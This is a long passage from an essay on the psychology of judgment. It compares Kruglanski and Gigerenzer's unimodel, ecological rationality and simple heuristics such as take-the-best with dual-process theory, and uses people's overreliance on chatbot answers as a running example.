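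The fourth experiment is in some ways the most telling because it used only arguments. The 174 students read two one-sentence arguments for the exam and then six longer ones. Among students who thought the exam was at least ten years away, making the short arguments strong rather than weak raised agreement from 0.93 to 2.20. It made almost no difference among students who expected the exam within a year. Making the long arguments strong raised agreement from 0.33 to 1.94 among students who expected the exam within a year, but hardly at all among the others. Short arguments therefore had the same pattern of effects as expertise had in the earlier research. However, the short arguments always came first, so we can't tell from this experiment whether length or order was responsible.

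Kruglanski and Gigerenzer summarise this research as showing that when a single line stated a source's expertise, people relied on it mainly if their processing potential was low. When they had to extract it from a long curriculum vitae, they relied on it mainly if their processing potential was high. The single-line result comes from the earlier persuasion research. In Kruglanski and Thompson's third experiment, two sentences about expertise swayed both distracted and undistracted readers. These findings are compatible if everyone can use short evidence but attentive people give it less weight when they find better evidence.

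People's use of statistics follows a similar pattern. Suppose a group has 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, and a man chosen from it at random enjoys mathematical puzzles. Many people will guess that he is an engineer, neglecting the base rate, which is the share of each profession in the group. Psychologists often present this as intuition overriding statistical reasoning. But in experiments by Chun and Kruglanski in 2006, which Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe, people used the base rate even under mental load when the experimenters stated it simply. When people had to work it out from several subsamples, they used it only if they had attention to spare. *The Impact of Motivation, Processing Difficulty and Cognitive Resources*, a University of Maryland thesis, also reports that people relied on statistical information when motivation was low or resources were limited, conditions in which the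 usual view implies they would ignore it.

These experiments vary how hard the evidence is to use. In a 2004 study, Pierro, Mannetti, Kruglanski and Sleeth-Keppler also considered how valid the rules were. People with limited processing potential chose the easy rule even when a better one was potentially available, while those with ample potential chose the most valid rule, whether it was easy or hard. Bröder and Newell found a consistent result in research on take-the-best, a rule for choosing between two options using only the most informative clue that separates them. On tasks that suited this rule, people who used it had higher IQs than those who used more complex ones. Bröder and Newell concluded that people need intelligence more for selecting a strategy than for carrying it out.

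### Conflicting rules and trusted sources

Sometimes two rules seem about equally valid and give different answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's example comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. A participant had to judge the lengths of lines after several other people, secretly working for Asch, had all given the same plainly wrong answer. "If my eyes show it, it is probably correct" then conflicted with "if everyone agrees on it, it is probably correct", and many participants went along with the group at least sometimes. In the unimodel, people usually follow the rule they believe more strongly, though the other rule can still interfere.

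Kruglanski and Gigerenzer use the same idea to reinterpret evidence for dual-process theory, such as people's readiness to accept the invalid argument about addictive things and cigarettes. On the unimodel, participants believed the conclusion because they had applied one rule to ordinary experience, and that rule interfered with the unfamiliar logical rule the experimenter wanted them to use. The interference should shrink as people practise the logical rule, and training does improve performance on some standard reasoning tasks. But a dual-process theorist would also expect training to help, so this finding doesn't decide between the two theories.

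Farid, who gave up his own right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, faced the same sort of conflict as Asch's participants. He had two rules, "if my math gives an answer, it is correct" and "if the chatbot gives an answer, it is correct", and he followed the second. A designer could help him by making him less confident in the chatbot or more confident in his math, but asking him to think again might do neither.

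Both of Farid's rules are source rules, which Kruglanski thinks people start learning in childhood. A source has epistemic authority for someone who takes its word as good evidence. Young children tend to give their parents this authority on every subject, following the rule that whatever a parent says is correct. As they grow up, they learn to trust different people on different subjects, such as a teacher on history and a friend on music, and to treat themselves as an authority on some. These source rules help them acquire other rules, since a pupil who trusts a teacher will accept the teacher's rules of arithmetic.

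Adults who are new to chatbots may go through something similar. On this view, Pollard's mistake was to trust ChatGPT on too many subjects. He may have come to trust it because it helped him with marketing copy, which is poor evidence that it would be right about Chile's entry rules. A child has years to learn that her father is good at cooking and bad at directions, and he probably sounds less sure of himself when he is lost. A chatbot's limits are harder to learn because it answers nearly everything in the same assured tone. Whether source rules suit AI therefore depends on the systems as well as their users.

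### A prediction for users of AI

The résumé experiments suggest a test with two chatbots that answer questions about entry requirements, one right 98% of the time and the other 60%. Some users would see the chatbot's record in one line above each answer. Others could find the same figure only on page nine of a technical document that comes with the chatbot. Half of each group would earn a bonus for every correct decision, and the other half would earn a flat fee.

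The unimodel predicts that the single line will guide everyone, so users will follow the better chatbot more than the worse one whether or not they can earn a bonus. The document should guide mainly the users who can earn a bonus, and even they may miss the figure if they are tired or busy. If information about a source is instead a shortcut for people who aren't thinking, the chatbot's record should matter most to the users without a bonus, wherever the researchers put it.

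The line would have to be informative. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is short enough for anyone to read, but it omits how often and about what, so it gives people little reason to change a rule like Pollard's. People would also have to believe the figure and see that it applied to their own question. A good line can help them decide which chatbot to consult, or whether to look elsewhere, but they can't use it to identify which four answers in ten are wrong. A user who rejected everything from the worse chatbot would throw away more correct answers than wrong ones.

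### Could anything refute the unimodel?

Kruglanski and Thompson's article drew fifteen commentaries, including one by Petty, Wheeler and Bizer. They replied to the commentaries in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). Defenders of the two-route models can accept the résumé experiments. Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, explain that in Petty and Cacioppo's model any variable, including the source, can affect the key processes of persuasion. A student who studies a résumé closely might be on the thoughtful route. The experiments are evidence against the idea that information about a source is always a shortcut, but the model doesn't assume this.

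Kruglanski and Thompson had some evidence on this point, because they asked students to list what they had thought while reading. With the long résumé, the author's expertise affected attitudes through students' thoughts about the exam in general and through arguments they came up with themselves, but not through their thoughts about the letter's arguments, which two-route researchers usually count as thoughtful processing. A defender could reply that inventing new arguments is thoughtful by any ordinary standard. And with the two-sentence description, the expertise did influence students' thoughts about the letter's arguments, as two-route researchers had found before.

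Defenders of two-route models also object that "rule" covers so much that nothing could refute the unimodel. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer find rules in visual illusions, conditioning and logic. For conditioning, they can cite Holyoak, Koh and Nisbett (1989), whose *A Theory of Conditioning* models classical conditioning, by which a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell, as a system of rules with different strengths. If the dog, a logician and Pollard are all using rules, saying that Pollard was using one explains very little. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison of the two theories, concludes that the unimodel explains nothing about persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo's model can't.

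Kruglanski and Gigerenzer reply by distinguishing following a rule from merely conforming to one. A falling apple conforms to Newton's laws but doesn't represent them mentally. Someone who gets out of bed when her alarm rings does represent the alarm and what it means, so she is following a rule, and she could forget it or learn another. This gives the word "rule" some content, but few people ever thought that judgment merely conforms to rules in the way the apple does. A more serious alternative is that people judge by similarity to cases they remember. Pollard may have felt that his question was like others that ChatGPT had answered well, without using any general rule about ChatGPT. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer concede that psychologists can't currently settle the debate between rules and similarity. They add that similarity also links an input to a conclusion. Counting it as a rule for that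 reason makes their theory harder to refute but less informative.

The unimodel's defenders have a stronger case when they point to its specific predictions. Kruglanski and Thompson predicted that the difficulty of the evidence would determine who used it, regardless of whether it concerned the source or the argument. Their experiments could easily have contradicted this. In *Theory and Metatheory in the Study of Dual Processing*, Evans and Stanovich defend dual-process theory against the charge that it is unfalsifiable by arguing that falsifiable predictions come from models of particular tasks, not from the broad framework. If that defence works for dual-process theory, it also works for the unimodel.

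But successful predictions about résumés don't establish that all judgment is of one kind. In *Three Models of Information Processing*, Wyer (2006) describes automatic mental procedures as if-then rules but still distinguishes them from deliberate ones. He thinks psychologists should stop asking whether judgment involves one process or several, and instead try to specify which operations occur at each stage and under what conditions.

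Perceived ecological rationality is probably the easiest part of the unimodel to abuse. If Pollard follows ChatGPT, a theorist can always say he must have thought it reliable, and if he ignores it, that he must not have. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to ask people how often they think chatbots are right about visas before showing them any advice, then see whether the answers predict who follows it. Shaw and Nave's finding that people with more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers is a partial test. But general trust in AI is a crude measure, since someone may trust a chatbot about recipes but not about visas.

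## Ecological rationality: when ignoring information pays

Kruglanski's unimodel is mainly about which rules people believe in, but people can believe firmly in a rule that works badly. Gerd Gigerenzer's programme of ecological rationality studies how well those rules work. Gigerenzer explains in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019) that a heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment. For example, following the crowd is a good way to find the exit of an unfamiliar railway station but a poor way to find a quiet beach.

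The same goes for careful thought. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that the accuracy of any judgment, intuitive or deliberate, depends on how well the rule behind it fits the situation. They cite an experiment in which experienced handball players made better decisions with no time to think than after inspecting a game scene for 45 seconds. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that expert golfers, but not novices, putt better when they have only three seconds. These findings are evidence against the idea that extra deliberation improves every judgment. They don't mean that travellers should hurry over visas, because athletes get immediate feedback on thousands of attempts.

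Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, trace ecological rationality to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that some properties of environments allow people to choose well by simpler methods than standard theories of rational choice recommend. Those theories recommend always listing the possible outcomes, weighing each by its probability and picking the option with the best average. This works for roulette, but Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it ridiculous to plan a picnic that way, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. Gigerenzer thinks most important decisions present the same difficulty.

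In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer restates his view that rationality means functioning well in the world rather than being logically consistent. He and two colleagues looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. In more than 100 studies of circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), they found nobody who had repeatedly lost money because of them. But few researchers had looked for such losses. Of more than 1,000 articles on a related inconsistency, only four tested for any harm, and Gigerenzer concedes that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove there is none.

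### Good errors

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer illustrate the approach with an optical illusion. Dots shaded in their upper part look like hollows, and dots shaded in their lower part look like bumps. If you turn the page upside down, the two swap. The visual system applies a rule that works if light comes from above and from a single source. For most of human history the light came from the sun or the moon, so the rule was nearly always right. On a flat page it gives the wrong answer, because the dots have no depth.

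They call this a "good" error, a systematic mistake that results from a reasonable bet on the environment and occurs only in unexpected circumstances. A person who could give up the rule would see the page correctly but keep misjudging real bumps and hollows. Deliberation doesn't help much, since the dots still seem to have depth even after people learn how the illusion works.

Pollard's mistake may have been a good error too, if chatbots are usually right about entry rules. We already know how light normally falls, but somebody would have to check how often chatbots are right. Even a high success rate might not justify relying on them if the occasional failure is very serious, as missing a conference can be.

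### Three ways to combine sources

Gigerenzer claims that people can sometimes judge more accurately by ignoring information. To test this, researchers need exact decision rules. They usually study choices between two options, such as which of two cities is larger, where several cues each favour one option or neither.

Someone who uses take-the-best looks at the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that favours either option, and chooses that option. FIFA ranks football teams in a tournament group in much the same way, by points and then by goal difference, so no number of goals can make up for a missing point. Tallying means counting the cues in favour of each option and treating them all as equal. Weighted adding gives each cue a weight that reflects its validity and picks the option with the larger total. *The environment matters* (Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski, 2013)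 describes a variant in which the weight is the log-odds of the validity *v*, or ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)).

Suppose Kira wants to know which of two mountain passes, A and B, has less snow. She asks four guides, who have been right about such questions 80%, 70%, 65% and 55% of the time. The best guide says A and the other three say B. Their log-odds weights are 1.39, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.20.

| Rule | Support for A | Support for B | Choice |
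|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Best guide | Ignored | A |
| Tallying | 1 | 3 | B |
| Adding log-odds, if the guides are independent | 1.39 | 1.67 | B |
| Adding log-odds, if the last three repeat one another | 1.39 | 0.85 | A |

If the guides formed their opinions independently, and both passes were equally likely to be right beforehand, adding log-odds gives the best answer. B then has about a 57% chance of being right. But if the two weakest guides just repeated what the 70% guide told them, their opinions add no information, and A has about a 63% chance. Kira hears the same four answers in both cases, so to choose well she has to know whether some guides are repeating what another told them.

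The result also depends on how often the best guide is right. If he were right more than about 84% of the time, Kira should follow him even against three independent guides. More generally, Gigerenzer and Brighton report a proof that no rule beats take-the-best when the cues are independent and each cue's log-odds are larger than the sum of the log-odds of all less valid cues.

The next table compares the rules over many questions. In its last column, the three weaker guides always share one opinion, which is right 70% of the time, and Kira doesn't know that they share it.

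| Rule | Correct with four independent guides | Correct when three guides share one opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Tallying, with a coin toss for ties | 75.5% | 70.0% |
| Adding log-odds as if the guides were independent | 81.2% | 70.0% |

With independent guides, Kira gets only about one more question right per 100 by weighing everyone's opinion than by following the best guide. If the others share an opinion without her knowing, she gets ten fewer right. Someone who can't tell whether her sources are independent therefore has a good reason to follow the best one. These figures fit a more general result that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite. Take-the-best should be more accurate than tallying when the cues overlap heavily and differ widely in their weights, and less accurate when they overlap little and have similar weights.

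None of this justifies relying on whichever source is easiest to reach. A traveller who used take-the-best and knew that the government's website was the most reliable source on visas would look there first and could then ignore the chatbot. But people often consult sources in order of convenience. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a similar order among red deer. A stag who wants to take over a rival's harem first compares roars, which carry through the forest, then walks alongside the rival, and fights only if neither contest is decisive. Fighting is the most valid test of strength, but it comes last because it requires close contact. Searching in order of convenience may mean stopping at a cue that is easy to get but not very good.

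### Bias and variance

Kira knew exactly how reliable each guide was. In real life she would have to estimate this from experience, which gives simple rules another advantage. After 20 answers, the record of a guide who is right 70% of the time will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. To weigh the four guides properly, Kira would also have to learn how often each of the six pairs makes the same mistakes. To use take-the-best, she only has to rank the guides by reliability, and tallying doesn't require a ranking.

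Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the advantage with a standard formula from statistics:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

If many hikers each learned about the guides from a different small sample of answers, they would reach different estimates. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the truth. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A flexible method usually has little bias because it can represent almost any pattern, but its variance is high because it also picks up chance patterns in each sample.

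They demonstrate this with an invented town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They fitted various curves to samples of 30 noisy observations. On average, a quadratic made better predictions than a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can match the true curve exactly. The tenth-degree polynomial did worse because it was flexible enough to fit the noise.

Simple rules have also done well on real data. In 1999, Gigerenzer, Czerlinski and Goldstein published 20 studies that tested how well different methods compared pairs, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression, which calculates the best-fitting weight for every cue, fitted the first half better than tallying did, but on average it predicted the second half worse than either tallying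 or take-the-best. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Ten of the data sets came from a regression textbook, so they weren't obviously chosen to put regression at a disadvantage.

If Gigerenzer and Brighton are right, shortcuts don't always sacrifice accuracy to save effort, because extra information can make predictions worse even when it takes no effort to get or use.

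Ordinary regression is fairly easy to beat when data are scarce, so Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods at judging which of two cities is larger. The complex methods seemed to do better once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities, but the final test included cities that the methods had already learned from, which favours methods that fit accidental details. When Brighton tested a range of complex methods only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed them at every sample size.

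He also tried a version of take-the-best that accounts for overlap between cues. It did no better than the complex methods, which suggests that take-the-best succeeds on this task because it ignores the overlap. In one artificial environment, however, the version that accounts for overlap won, even though plain take-the-best had no bias there. Statisticians can also reduce variance without ignoring any cue completely, for instance with ridge regression, which shrinks the weights. So the results favour restraint when data are scarce, but restraint doesn't require relying on one good reason.

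The conditions that suit one-reason rules seem to be common. *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) lists three. Any one of them is enough for a one-reason rule to have no more bias than a linear model that uses every cue. The first is that each cue outweighs all the lesser cues combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The second is dominance, where one option is better on every cue. The third, cumulative dominance, is a weaker version of the second. Şimşek found these conditions very often in 51 real data sets. In the median data set, a one-reason rule did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases.

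### How people learn which rule to use

One objection is that Kira can safely ignore three guides only if she knows something about them, such as that they copy each other. A rule that saves effort isn't much use if people must study the environment before choosing it. Some theorists replied that people weigh the pros and cons of each strategy. But Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that to do that, people would need a strategy for weighing strategies, and another for choosing that one.

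Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoid this regress by assuming that people learn from success and failure. In their theory, a person has an expectancy *q* for each strategy, which is roughly a running total of how well it has paid. The probability of using strategy *i* is its share of the total:

*p*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) / Σ *q*(*j*)

Whenever a strategy produces a payoff, its expectancy rises by that amount, and the person becomes more likely to use it again, even without understanding why it works.

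Rieskamp and Otto had participants choose repeatedly between investments. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer report that when the cues differed greatly in validity, the share of choices consistent with take-the-best rose from 28% to 71% over the experiment. When the cues had similar validities, it fell to 12%. The participants evidently adapted, though a person can make a choice consistent with take-the-best without using it.

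Rieskamp applied the theory to an earlier experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 participants predicted which of two shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for each correct answer and could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each. Someone who bought all six would earn at most 1 penny a round, while someone who guessed would average 3.5 pence. Participants who calculated the costs and benefits should therefore have rejected weighted adding, which uses all the evidence, from the start. Instead, Rieskamp estimates that they began with a slight preference for weighted adding over take-the-best, 59% to 41%, and moved towards take-the-best with experience. He estimates that the average participant would have found the two strategies about equally attractive after three successes with take-the-best.

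This kind of learning depends on feedback, which people often don't get. If Kira hikes over pass A, she may never find out how much snow there was on B. Her experience can also become outdated. In a 2006 experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, most participants kept their old strategy after the payoffs changed, and a hint about the change made little difference. Rieskamp's theory can explain this, because a long run of successes builds a high expectancy that takes many rounds to overcome.

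People can also learn from others. A hiking club might tell Kira who the best guide is. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) discuss ways of ordering cues that don't require each person to learn the order alone. This is part of their reply to critics who think take-the-best only looks simple because the hard part, ranking the cues, has already been done. They also argue that when people do have to learn the order themselves, a rough one based on limited knowledge is easier to work out and can still perform well.

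### How often people use simple rules

A rule can predict well without being the one people use. Newell and colleagues concluded that, by the end of their experiment, 11 of the 24 participants most likely used take-the-best and 9 weighed the evidence in some way. Information in that experiment was so expensive that weighing it all was a losing strategy. Modelling from 2026 suggests that take-the-best fits few people. When information is free, people tend to look at more of it. Kämmer and colleagues studied 240 people who chose between oil-drilling sites, alone or in pairs, and could look up any cue for free. They did better from the start in the environment that suited weighted adding, which suggests that this was their default, but they also learned to adapt when take-the-best was the better rule.

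This default is hard to reconcile with the popular version of dual-process theory, in which people use shortcuts unless they make an effort to do more. In a 2003 experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, take-the-best paid slightly better. About 60% of undistracted participants used it, compared with 26% of those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. The distracted participants could still combine several cues, but they had more trouble discovering that they didn't need to. Bröder and Newell's finding about IQ is consistent with this.

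However, participants in that experiment could see the cues on a screen. When participants had to recall the cues from memory, distraction made them more likely to use take-the-best, as a dual-process theorist would expect. Combining a few visible facts seems to take little effort, while retrieving them takes a lot.

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* offers some support for both take-the-best and weighted adding. It combines an experiment on more than 2,300 people with a computer search for strategies that make good use of limited time and computation. The search arrived at both rules on its own. So Gigerenzer was probably right that take-the-best is a sensible rule for some environments, even if he overestimated how often people use it.

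### Environments built to exploit simple rules

Kira's guides had nothing to gain by misleading her. In what Evans and Stanovich call a hostile environment, someone gains by misleading the decision maker. Suppose the owner of a lodge on pass B wants more hikers to come his way. If hikers tally the guides' opinions, he can pay three mediocre guides to recommend B. If they all follow the best guide, he only has to pay that one. Once that guide is taking the owner's money, his record of being right 80% of the time is no longer much reason to trust him.

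The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a similar objection in 2003. He argued that simple rules work in environments that don't respond to the people using them, as when someone catches a ball, but fail against rivals and cheats, as when someone tries to catch a liar.

Hertwig and colleagues reply that other people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, and that simple rules work well under uncertainty. In game theory, the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. Playing it is optimal only if the opponent plays it too. A simpler rule is to assume that the opponent will choose at random, and pick the action with the highest average payoff. To find out where such rules succeed, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran a computer tournament between ten strategies in 969 environments, ranging from cooperative to competitive.

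But in that tournament the computer drew the payoffs at random and the players met only once. No player could study an opponent's habits and then design a game to exploit them, which is what the lodge owner does. The tournament is better evidence about rivals than about people who control the environment.

Complex rules can also fail. If the owner pays all four guides, Kira will choose B however carefully she weighs their opinions. To be safe, she needs a cue that is hard to fake. Stags may be able to rely on roars because a weak stag can't easily sound like a strong one, whereas a guide can say "B" as easily as "A". A rule that Kira could apply in seconds, such as ignoring any guide who takes money from a lodge, might protect her better than a long comparison of the guides' arguments.

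She would first have to suspect that somebody was paying them. Experience may not teach her this, because pass B may be good enough that she never regrets going there. Deliberation could help here by leading her to ask who gains if she follows the advice, though she would still need a way to find out.

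## One kind of thinking or two?

When Kira stops to ask who gains from the guides' advice, dual-process theorists would say she is switching to a different kind of thinking, while Kruglanski and Gigerenzer would say she is doing more of the kind she was already doing. The answer matters for AI if deliberation can produce right answers that intuition can't, because then slowing users down would help them in a way nothing else could.

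### Sixty-four combinations

The critics start from the features that people associate with the two systems, of which Kruglanski and Gigerenzer list six. On the usual account, intuitive judgments are associative, quick, unconscious, effortless, heuristic and error-prone, while deliberate ones are rule-based, slow, conscious, effortful, analytic and rational. Six features with two values each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If the features always occur together, only two of those combinations ever occur.

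Some of the 62 clearly occur. A gambler can decide, after some thought, to bet on whichever tennis player's name she recognises. She is consciously using a heuristic, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer report that this one predicted the winners of men's matches at Wimbledon at least as well as the official rankings. Ines, the accountant, tested a chatbot for a month before she began accepting its answers within seconds, so she is quick but probably not error-prone.

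The psychologists Keren and Schul made a similar case in 2009. They added that speed and effort are matters of degree, and that the two supposed systems don't operate independently. A theorist could choose a cut-off, such as calling any judgment made within two seconds intuitive, but Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say that nobody has seriously tried to define one. Melnikoff and Bargh go further in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018). They argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control correlate at all, and they say psychologists should abandon the two types.

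Evans and Stanovich call the argument from 64 combinations a straw man, because no theory in psychology could predict perfect correlations. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose there are two types of process, and each of the six features matches its type 90% of the time, independently of the others. Even with such a strong pattern, all six features would line up in only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of judgments. If the features were unrelated, and each as common as its opposite, the figure would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. A few counterexamples like Ines therefore show only that the alignment isn't perfect. Researchers would have to classify a large and varied sample of judgments on every feature to tell a strong pattern from none.

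### What the defining features predict

Evans and Stanovich think they need only one feature that divides all processes in two, and they use working memory and autonomy for this. *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), a letter they both signed in reply to an article by Melnikoff and Bargh, argues that dual-process theory doesn't require the features to align and could rest on a single dichotomy.

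Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature can't predict anything if it doesn't correlate with other features. They also quote papers in which the researchers who wrote the letter describe Type 1 processes as fast, unconscious and so on, as if these features did go together.

They are right about the extreme case. If we knew only that Type 2 thinking uses working memory, we couldn't say whether it would have helped Pollard. But Evans and Stanovich predict that Type 2 thinking and high cognitive ability will go with right answers when a task is new and people want to get it right, and that the link with ability will weaken when a familiar cue makes the answer easy to find. The link with ability followed this pattern in Peter Wason's puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 10% of people solve the abstract version, and ability helps, but the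 correlation largely disappears when the cards have certain kinds of realistic content.

These predictions could have failed, so the theory is testable. However, they depend on assumptions about which tasks are hard and which cues are familiar, and a unimodel theorist who made the same assumptions could predict much the same results. For example, such a theorist could expect able people to do better on the abstract puzzle because its rule is hard to apply.

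The strict definition is also awkward to apply to reliance on AI. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of processing from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that range from careful to casual. Anyone who reads a chatbot's reply is already doing some Type 2 thinking, so the difference between skimming it and studying it is largely one of mode, which even Evans and Stanovich regard as a matter of degree.

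### Correct first intuitions

Wim De Neys also signed the letter, but he has criticised dual-process theory while working within it. He mainly objects to exclusivity, the assumption that when intuition and logic conflict, only deliberation can produce the logical answer. He adds that his criticism applies equally to theories that propose a single kind of process.

He gives the example of a game in which people choose one of two trays and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. People often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, even though it gives them a 9% chance of winning and the small tray gives them 10%. Under exclusivity, anyone who picks the small tray must first have felt drawn to the large one and then corrected themselves.

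Two-response experiments test this directly. Participants first give the first answer that comes to mind, usually against a deadline or while holding something else in memory. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. Bago and De Neys (2017) reported four such experiments in *Fast logic?*. De Neys reports that in these and later studies, people who ended with the right answer had often given it the first time. Others corrected a wrong first answer, but less often. Researchers found the same pattern with moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and with choices between keeping money and sharing it.

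The finding concerns people who end up with the right answer, and on many of these puzzles they are a minority. It doesn't mean that most first intuitions are right.

A second line of evidence comes from experiments that try to prevent deliberation. Lawson, Larrick and Soll did this in 2020 on a wide range of classic reasoning tasks, and accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. If the right answers had depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much further. Some of the remaining correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but it is hard to believe that most were.

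A defender of exclusivity can reply that participants deliberated a little before the deadline. De Neys concedes that nobody can rule this out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. But the theory's supporters relied on the same deadlines and memory tasks when the results seemed to favour exclusivity, and making these constraints more demanding typically hasn't changed the two-response results.

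Even people who get the answer wrong often seem to notice that something is wrong. They take longer to choose between the two trays, and feel less confident, than when the large tray has 11 red marbles and is the better choice by both number and proportion. A few studies have failed to find this effect.

Evans and Stanovich's theory can accommodate quick correct answers because it counts well-practised skills as Type 1 processes. The results are a bigger problem for the popular account, in which people avoid an AI's mistakes by thinking longer. Deliberation could cause overreliance if someone saw at once that the ball costs 5 cents, but then reasoned her way to the chatbot's answer of 10 cents because chatbots are usually good at arithmetic.

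### Knowing when to deliberate

De Neys's other criticism is that dual-process theorists haven't explained how people know when to deliberate. The standard answer is that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when their answers conflict. But System 2 must already be running to produce a conflicting answer, so the conflict can't be what activates it.

Theorists have tried several ways around this, and De Neys finds a problem with each. System 2 might monitor with very little effort. If that is enough to find the right answer, the answer didn't need effortful thinking, and if it isn't, the monitoring can't detect the conflict. A third system that compares the two answers (unrelated to Shaw and Nave's System 3) would still have to wait for System 2 to produce one. If both systems always run, no switch is needed, but people would waste effort on easy questions, and quick answers would have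 to wait for slow ones. Finally, people might deliberate only when they have no intuition or someone tells them to. This is at least coherent, but it can't explain why some people correct their mistakes unprompted.

De Neys's own solution is to give up exclusivity. Intuition can suggest both answers, and people deliberate when the two are close enough in strength to leave them uncertain.

On this account, Pollard didn't check ChatGPT's answer because no competing answer came to mind. If he had vaguely remembered a colleague applying for a Chilean visa, he might have hesitated. An outside surprise can also trigger deliberation, so an airline's email about entry documents might have made him deliberate.

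People might also learn from experience when it helps to think harder, much as Rieskamp and Otto's participants learned which strategy to use. This avoids the circularity, but it isn't reassuring about AI. A user whose chatbot has never caused her visible trouble will learn that checking its answers is a waste of time, even if some of them were wrong and she never found out.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's unimodel has a related gap because it doesn't explain what could have led Pollard to doubt his rule. He already had good reason to care about the answer and presumably enough time to look for a better source.

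### Belief bias as a test case

Both sides claim to explain belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. In Evans and colleagues' 1983 experiments, one valid argument was that no police dogs are vicious and some highly trained dogs are vicious, so some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. A similar-looking but invalid argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Those premises imply instead that some cigarettes are not addictive. The table gives the share of participants who accepted each kind of argument.

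| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points and a valid argument raised it by 32. Participants therefore responded to logic, but less than to believability.

A dual-process theorist sees a clash of systems, in which a Type 1 process favours the believable conclusion and Type 2 reasoning sometimes overrides it. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see a clash of rules. The acceptance rates can't settle the matter, and Evans and Stanovich agree that they establish only two influences on the answers, not two kinds of process. Apart from the finding that hurry and distraction strengthen the influence of belief, they rely on this evidence:

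- Different brain regions are active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief.
- People with higher cognitive ability resist belief better, but only when the experimenter specifically tells them to reason logically.
- Most people can explain the reasoning behind a right answer, while Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who cited a conclusion's believability as the reason for a wrong one.

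The unimodel can explain most of this. If the logical rule is harder to apply, distraction should disrupt its use first. Two rules with different contents may well involve different brain regions. Able people who haven't received strict instructions may judge a conclusion by whether it is true, which is sensible in everyday reasoning. People can also follow a rule without being able to state it, as outfielders usually do when they catch a ball.

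Evans and Stanovich anticipate the reply about easier rules and find it implausible given the evidence as a whole. Their position is reasonable, but a better experiment would make the logic easy and the belief harder to check. Participants would see a very simple argument whose conclusion takes a moment to verify, such as "some months with 31 days have no R in their names" (May is one). If memory load then weakened the influence of belief but not of logic, theorists could no longer treat belief as the automatic part. Newman, Gibb and Thompson argued in 2017 that rule-based reasoning can be fast and belief-based reasoning slow, as we would expect under the unimodel.

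### Sixty choices between two stocks

Much of the argument so far depends on inferring how people think from their right and wrong answers. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) instead compares exact models of how people might combine advice, using data from 128 people who each made 60 choices between two imaginary stocks. For every choice, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well or badly, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. In one example, the experts had been right 80%, 70%, 65% and 55% of the time, the same as Kira's guides.

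Forst and Glöckner told 67 participants to decide intuitively, spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and reflectively and to take their time. The first group averaged 5.6 seconds per choice and the second 9.2. The stocks weren't real, so a choice counted as correct if it matched the answer from probability theory for independent experts. The first group chose correctly 87% of the time and the second 91%.

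Three of the models were take-the-best, tallying and a version of weighted adding. The fourth was a network model called parallel constraint satisfaction. Each expert and each stock is a node with a level of activation. A favourable prediction from an expert raises the stock's activation, an unfavourable one lowers it, and the two stocks suppress each other. Activation also flows back from stocks to experts, so once one stock has more activation, the experts who favour it gain influence and the others lose some. These updates repeat until the network settles. The stock with more activation is the predicted choice, the gap between the stocks predicts confidence, and the number of updates predicts how long the person will take to choose.

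The strength of each expert's input depends on how often the expert is right, *v*, and on a sensitivity parameter *P*:

*w* = (*v* − 0.5)^*P*

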